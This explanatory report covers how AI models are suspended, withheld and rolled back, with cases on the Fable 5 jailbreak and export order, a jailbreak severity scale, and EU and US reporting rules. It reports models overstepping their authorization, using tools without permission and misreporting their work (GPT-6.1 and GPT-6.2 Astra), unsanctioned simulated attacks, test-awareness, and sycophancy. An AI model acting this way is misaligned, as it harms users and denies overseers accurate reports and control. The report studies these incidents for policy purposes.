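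Anthropic's test results are more relevant to that question. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this help from attackers, and *r* was close to zero.

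Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same technique would unlock the abilities of Mythos on other software. Anthropic's fuller review concluded that it did not, but that review came after the order. If *h* was large enough, the worry could have justified a suspension of a few days while the government's own experts tried the technique on several models. A suspension of almost three weeks is harder to justify, especially since Anthropic was already saying on June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws.

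The order was also poorly matched to the stated danger. It covered Mythos 5, although the jailbreak could hardly give Mythos users abilities they didn't already have. The restriction on foreigners ended up stopping American companies from using the models to defend their own systems, which made the suspension more damaging without preventing any more harm by foreign attackers.

Outsiders criticized both the government and Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. The government and Anthropic were already in a legal dispute. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using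 them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for advertising its models as too dangerous to release broadly, writing that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release."

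On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms the next day and to the cloud companies' platforms later.

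By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts still got through, independently of one another, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring team might notice repeated attempts. Anthropic also said government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tried the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the testers did hold that view, the case for having taken the model down is weaker.

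The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more when it announced the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was worth making. Within days, users complained about more restrictions on coding and about blocked answers to basic biology questions.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak. It was drafting these criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies them to the Amazon finding.

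| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools can do | None, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many tasks or targets | Several vulnerabilities, but apparently one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | The technique leads to a working attack with little skill or effort | Unclear from public accounts |
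| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Low if only Amazon had it, higher if other companies found it independently |

In a later draft, Anthropic turned these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score each criterion and add up the scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, they assign CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, they can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

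The scores can be added, even though the quantities in the suspension rule multiply, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The scores therefore behave roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, CJS-4 is 125 times as serious as CJS-1.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0 regardless of its scores on the other criteria. Anthropic drafted the scale after its dispute with the government, and the special treatment of capability gain settles that dispute in its favor. The principle is still reasonable, because removing help that attackers can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. A government assessor who suspected the technique would work on harder targets could have given a higher score for capability gain,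 and the two sides would have had a specific claim to test.

Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software used by a huge number of websites. Security researchers made it public in December 2021, and a jailbroken model that discovered it then would have given attackers something new. A model that found it today would score zero on capability gain, because every security scanner already detects it. Suspensions should therefore be reviewed as other models gain the same capabilities.

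With a moving baseline, a whole industry can also justify doing nothing. Suppose five companies sell models that give equally dangerous help once jailbroken. Each can correctly point out that suspending its own model would achieve little while the other four remain available, so none acts. Suspending all five together might prevent most of the harm, but only a government or a binding agreement between the companies could make that happen.

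CNAS proposes four criteria. Three (universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely the technique has spread) overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale, since an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do far more damage than a single bad answer can.

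CNAS also links severity to a range of responses: patching the jailbreak, strengthening the safeguards more generally, limiting access to users with verified identities, and ending public access. Anthropic is less specific. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but it did not say whether these could include suspending the model. Its example of such a jailbreak also sets a very high bar, because attackers would already be using it to devastate power grids or banks.

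A scale is useful only if researchers have somewhere to send their findings. Anthropic opened a reporting program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and assigned a team to watch the main channels day and night. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the program for letting researchers publish their findings and alert other developers, but points out that it doesn't pay researchers or cover jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons.

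### Who should decide

The developer of a hosted model can act fastest and has the best evidence, but it loses money by suspending the model. A government has less reason to protect the developer's revenue, but it may have less technical knowledge and its own political motives. The Fable case raised doubts about both the government's knowledge and its motives.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for assessing jailbreaks. Their staff would reproduce each reported attack, test it on models from different companies and judge its severity before the government chose a response. Had this process existed in June, someone other than Anthropic would have checked whether weaker models could do the same. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* also calls for a predictable process, but doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, since large companies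 might shape the rules to keep competitors out.

A sensible division of authority would let either side quickly suspend a model for a few days, but require independent test results and published reasons for a longer suspension. The developer should be free to take down its own model, but should need someone else's agreement to restore it after a severe failure, because that is when its financial interest most conflicts with caution. Mistakes would still happen, but a wrong suspension would last days instead of weeks.

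### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorization, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model had used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignments, without asking permission.

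These failings are worse together, because an agent that oversteps its instructions and conceals what it did may leave the user unaware of damage they might otherwise have undone.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with OpenAI's decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the company was making it. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor might not have shown the same restraint. Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also mostly welcomed the decision and asked for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

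It is also unclear what the threshold for withdrawal was. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the already released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may exaggerate what it would do in real use. But such a result would have been a strong argument against releasing a new model, and people were already using this one.

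In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the company's findings that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So a model passed despite being worse than GPT-6 Astra at one form of honest reporting. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse at this, or its tendency to exceed its authority may have been the deciding factor. If OpenAI published a pass mark for each test, outsiders could tell these explanations apart. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes a good score less reassuring.

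### Should the bar for withholding be lower?

A developer should need less evidence to hold a model back than to withdraw it, mainly because holding it back costs less. No business depends on an unreleased model, and users can keep working with the previous one. If this reduces the daily cost in the earlier example from 5 to 1, the probability of harm that justifies keeping the model off the market falls from 10% to 2%. OpenAI could also reuse GPT-6.1's base model for later versions, so most of the investment was not lost.

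The gap should be much larger for an open-weight model. Withholding the weights before publication prevents all use of them, so *r* can be close to 1. Removing the download page after publication might stop only a tenth of the harmful use. In the example, no amount of evidence would then justify removal, so a developer that waits for proof of harm may get it too late to act on it.

Delaying a release deprives people of a better model, and they rarely know what they have missed, so a cautious developer may underestimate the loss. The old model may also be more dangerous. If an update fixes a serious fault but introduces a smaller one, withholding it keeps the serious fault in use. Developers should compare a new model with whatever people will use in the meantime, including competitors' models.

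If withdrawing a model takes stronger evidence than blocking its release, a developer with doubts about the model may also prefer to release it before testing is finished. Withdrawal can be slow under such a standard, as with the drug Makena, which took four years to remove from the market. For a hosted model, a developer could avoid this problem by keeping the stricter pre-release standard throughout a staged rollout, until the monitoring results are in.

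## Who must report harm and who can order a withdrawal

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to get a general-purpose AI model withdrawn from the EU market. The United States has no law written for that purpose, so the Commerce Department turned to export controls in June to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Duties to report harm are more common, but many authorities that receive the reports cannot order a withdrawal.

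### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers, the companies that place these models on the EU market, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days.

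The EU's Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives companies between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. This period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

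The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* points out. A company that doesn't sign still has to report, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay.

Signatories also have to look for harm, and the Code suggests doing so through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It also suggests watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, which a developer can do even after publishing a model's weights. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business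 days.

A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone is usually a near miss under the Code, so the two-day to 15-day deadlines don't apply. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably have been a near miss. The company may still have to revise its Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, but the Code requires only that it do so within a "reasonable amount of time".

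### The separate rules for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. A hospital tool built on a general-purpose model could fall under both reporting regimes. The tool's maker would then report to the national authority, and the model's developer would report to the AI Office.

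National authorities can also restrict, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its provider lacks the required technical documentation and doesn't correct this in time, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*.

The main duties for these systems are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reports covers only Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* suggests that developers of general-purpose models use the guidance as a reference anyway.

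### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

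- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident, results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

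This list is much narrower than the EU's. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the Code has five days to report the theft, while SB 53 requires no report. If a company suspects that months of conversation with its chatbot contributed to a user's suicide, it has ten days to report the death under the Code, but in California it would probably not have to report it. But California's fourth category covers deception that has not yet harmed anyone, which the Code would generally treat as a near miss.

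New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit may take place after the developer has already replaced a dangerous model.

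SB 53 gives California no power to order a model off the market. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but would need another law, such as one against unfair business practices, to ask a court to order a withdrawal. Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws mainly require transparency and reporting. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, so the publicity may matter more than the money.

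### How the deadlines compare with those for drugs

| Who reports | What triggers the report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model, under the EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
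| Provider of a high-risk system in the EU, once the rules apply | Disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement; death; other serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Frontier developer in California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Large frontier developer in New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Maker of a drug on sale in the US | Serious reaction that the label does not mention | 15 days |
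| Maker of a drug on sale in the EU | Any serious suspected reaction | 15 days |
| Sponsor of a drug trial | Unexpected suspected reaction that kills or threatens life | 7 days |

The AI reporting deadlines are as short as those for drugs on sale, or shorter, but a drug company's reporting period starts much more easily. It starts once the company has the basic details of a suspected reaction, even if its own staff doubt that the drug was responsible. Under the EU Code, the period starts only when the developer itself suspects that its model played a part. This gives developers a reason not to investigate too closely, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that its model was involved.

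### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*, text as of July 2026). The Commission can request milder measures to reduce a risk, such as a new filter, only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition. Read literally, the article requires less specific evidence for a withdrawal request than for a milder one, though the Commission would have trouble defending a withdrawal as necessary if it had not tested the model.

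Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. In the Fable dispute, such a procedure might have legally bound Anthropic to use its new classifier while leaving the model available.

A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes requests for withdrawal as a means of enforcing the Act. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The recital also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, under which a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is urgent. The Commission could begin using these powers only in August 2026, a year after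 the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code also asks signatories to act on their own if they find that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be. They must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" and assess the risks again. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but these must include a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. These requirements go further than many developers' own frameworks.

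The AI Office's ability to check these judgments depends partly on its staffing. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department's directive of June 12 was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls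 the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the department relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department require a license if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The second provision fits the order poorly, because the order also covered civilians from other countries, such as Canada.

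Both provisions also apply only if there is an export. If Anthropic sent its weights to a laboratory abroad, the case would be fairly simple. The "deemed export" rule also treats releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, which could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But an ordinary user types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

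Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a "considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act when the letter went out. The bill would give BIS authority over remote access, and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had it.

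The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible, in which a copy trained on a model's answers may eventually acquire some of its technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. Most Fable users were not trying to copy it, so the risk of distillation would better justify limits on suspicious accounts than a ban on every foreigner.

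Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that the model's answers are the export. An answer might contain information necessary to develop something already under export controls. This theory avoids the argument about release, since the user clearly receives the answer. However, the June letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help develop.

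Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

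No court has settled these questions in the Fable case. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The objections to treating ordinary access as an export look stronger than the replies. Still, a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before challenging it, so even a legally doubtful order can take a hosted model offline for weeks.

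Such an order also gives the government leverage over later releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when the government partly restored Mythos 5 on June 26, its letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with it on protocols, standards and releases for the models. The same day, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at first because the government had asked it to, without needing to impose a license requirement.

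### Where export controls can affect published weights

Export controls depend on someone who can withhold the item. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, these controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that they have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods.

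American rules have mostly not restricted published weights. The export regulations contain an exception for published software, which Anthropic could plausibly have invoked even for its hosted models, according to Harvard Law Review. The exception is a much better fit for weights that anyone can download. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not those of open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

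A government could require developers to get a license before publishing weights. In the United States, a developer might challenge that requirement as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. An American license also would not stop a foreign developer from publishing. The day after the Fable directive, the Chinese developer Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised its borderless access, according to Lawfare.

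Hardware and hosting contracts offer more control after publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the rule limits remote use by controlling the physical chips, BIS doesn't have to show that computing over the internet is an export. However, the rule mainly targets training and would do little about a model that someone already runs on their own hardware.

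Hosting contracts matter because many businesses pay another company to run open-weight models for them. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has begun to require commercial agreements from American companies that host a new model. If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, those agreements would clearly count as doing business with it, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. American hosts would then have to stop hosting the model, but people with their own copies could keep using them. If the license were fully permissive and there were no contract, the government would have a harder time showing that a host was dealing with the developer.

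### What "recall" would mean for an open-weight model

The AI Act does not exempt open-weight models from Article 93. Its open-source exemption frees some providers from documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. Giving the weights away in the course of a commercial activity still counts as supplying a model, under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The European Commission says the rules also apply to providers outside the EU. However, it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

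The Act is less clear about what the Commission could demand. Its definitions of withdrawal and recall cover AI systems, but Article 93 uses the same words for models. If the definitions also apply to models, a recall only has to be "aiming to achieve" its result, so a provider could comply by trying, even if thousands of copies survive.

The Commission could reasonably ask the provider to delete the download page, ask other platforms to take down their copies, warn the businesses it knows are using the model, and end hosting contracts where the terms allow. It could also ask for a repaired version. But the provider can't erase files from other people's computers or easily cancel permission it has already given. The MIT license, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.2, lets people copy, change and redistribute the software and has no end date.

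Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power. A person who removes them and posts the result may therefore escape a provider's duties, and the original developer has no control over the new copy.

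The Code treats publication as the end of control over a model's weights. Signatories must protect the weights against theft only until they publish or securely delete them.

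## Rolling back a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, whether under orders or because of its own doubts, since the developer or its partners control the servers. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues published the first full procedure for doing so, which covers only hosted models. It has four stages, adapted from how companies respond to computer break-ins: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

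Developers have since adopted parts of the procedure. Anthropic staff watch day and night for reports of jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives business customers time to move off old models. But there is still no standard practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the response to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for shared playbooks and rehearsals.

### Matching the correction to the harm

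O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of correction. They recommend filters against dangerous biological designs and frequency limits against mass-produced misinformation. The other matches in the table follow from what each measure does.

| Correction | What the developer does | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain accounts, or admits only approved ones | Misuse by people the developer can identify |
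| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts, automated actions or the number of users | Harm that grows with volume, such as misinformation |
| Limits on capabilities | Filters answers, or trains the model out of a dangerous skill | Answers that are dangerous whoever receives them |
| Limits on uses | Bans risky applications, or cuts the model off from other software | Errors that matter mainly in certain settings, such as a power plant |
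| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power or deletes it | Severe harm that has no known cause or that milder measures can't contain |

Researchers found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing thousands of sexualized images an hour of real people who had not consented (Nolan, 2026). xAI first responded on January 9, 2026, by restricting image generation to paying subscribers. This was a poor match for the problem, because limiting who can use the tool doesn't stop subscribers from making such images. The restriction also applied only on the social network X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app.

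Five days later, the company announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also planned to block some images by location, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. Limiting what the model can do suits this harm better than limiting who can use it, because the image hurts the person in it no matter who requested it.

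### Preparing to act

A response plan should name the people who can restrict the model and the events that allow them to do so. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. In one of their scenarios, the head of the security team shuts down a model around five in the morning without waking the chief executive, because the plan allows it.

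Some failures happen too fast even for that. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also suggest automatic triggers. In the same scenario, most customers lose access once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Such a trigger would probably miss sycophancy, which users often like, and a group of hostile users could set it off.

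If a developer has guaranteed customers by contract that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, it may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid paying refunds. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions for safety into these contracts and working out the cost of compensation before release.

The developer also has to save whatever it might want to restore. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing a rollback like any other recovery procedure. For an AI agent, the saved package may include its settings, tool versions, request-routing rules, and memory format. An old model may not work properly with memories a newer one wrote in a different format.

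### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, users' saved memories and fresher data. One change affected reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and learns to write more of the kind that score well. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

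OpenAI trusted the good test results and the trial users over the doubts of some expert testers, and later said this was the wrong decision. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time but hadn't made it an explicit part of the experts' testing, and some of the experts were more worried about the model's tone. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

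The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. OpenAI added new instructions on Sunday night that eased much of the problem, but the full rollback lasted into Tuesday because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty version for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

This was very fast compared with drug withdrawals, which come a median of six years after the first report of a reaction. The fault was also unusually easy to spot because it showed in ordinary conversations.

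O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. The new instructions and the rollback only contained the problem. To fix the cause, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testing by hand, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one in advance. Most importantly, it said bad behavior such as deception could now block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' judgment and users liked the model.

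OpenAI acted consistently with that promise in September 2026, when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over behavior of this kind.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic needed longer to correct a problem with Claude Code, its programming agent. Users complained for six weeks about declining quality, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). There turned out to be three separate causes:

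| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug in how the product stored earlier work | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

In internal tests, the first change had made results only slightly worse on most tasks and waits much shorter, The Decoder reported. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems either. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

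The model's weights had not changed, so restoring an old copy would have had no effect. A developer therefore needs a dated record of every change to the product and the share of users who received it. The developer can then compare complaints from users with and without each change.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI gave users no notice period. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that once an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and chats started with them opened in GPT-5. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. On August 12 he added that if the company removed it again, it would give "plenty of notice." He also said it was a mistake to suddenly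 remove models that people relied on for work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One person who used the model in a creative business called its loss without notice "a huge blow." Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn complaints into organized protest, though the data show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, and users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post, so the study can't show how common such dependence was.

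On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement and gave a better measure, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users a few months earlier. The share was probably higher among paying users because OpenAI had restored the model only for them.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, after about two weeks' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it in Custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI had first tried to remove the model overnight, but removing it took 190 days even for ordinary users.

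OpenAI would presumably have moved faster if GPT-4o had been helping people make weapons, so the case is more relevant to slow psychological harm. Wu notes that OpenAI had said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. The people who protested hardest may therefore have included some whom GPT-4o was harming, and their protest is not good evidence that they were better off with it. But suddenly removing a chatbot may also hurt people who depend on it, so a developer has reason to give notice unless the danger is urgent.

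*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that the opportunity to control a model's behavior disappears as more people become attached to the model. That seems too strong, because OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o. But users objected again when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

Companies find it easier to withdraw a model or feature that few people rely on. In 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. In summer 2026, an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Instagram lasted a week, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026).

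### Practical obstacles

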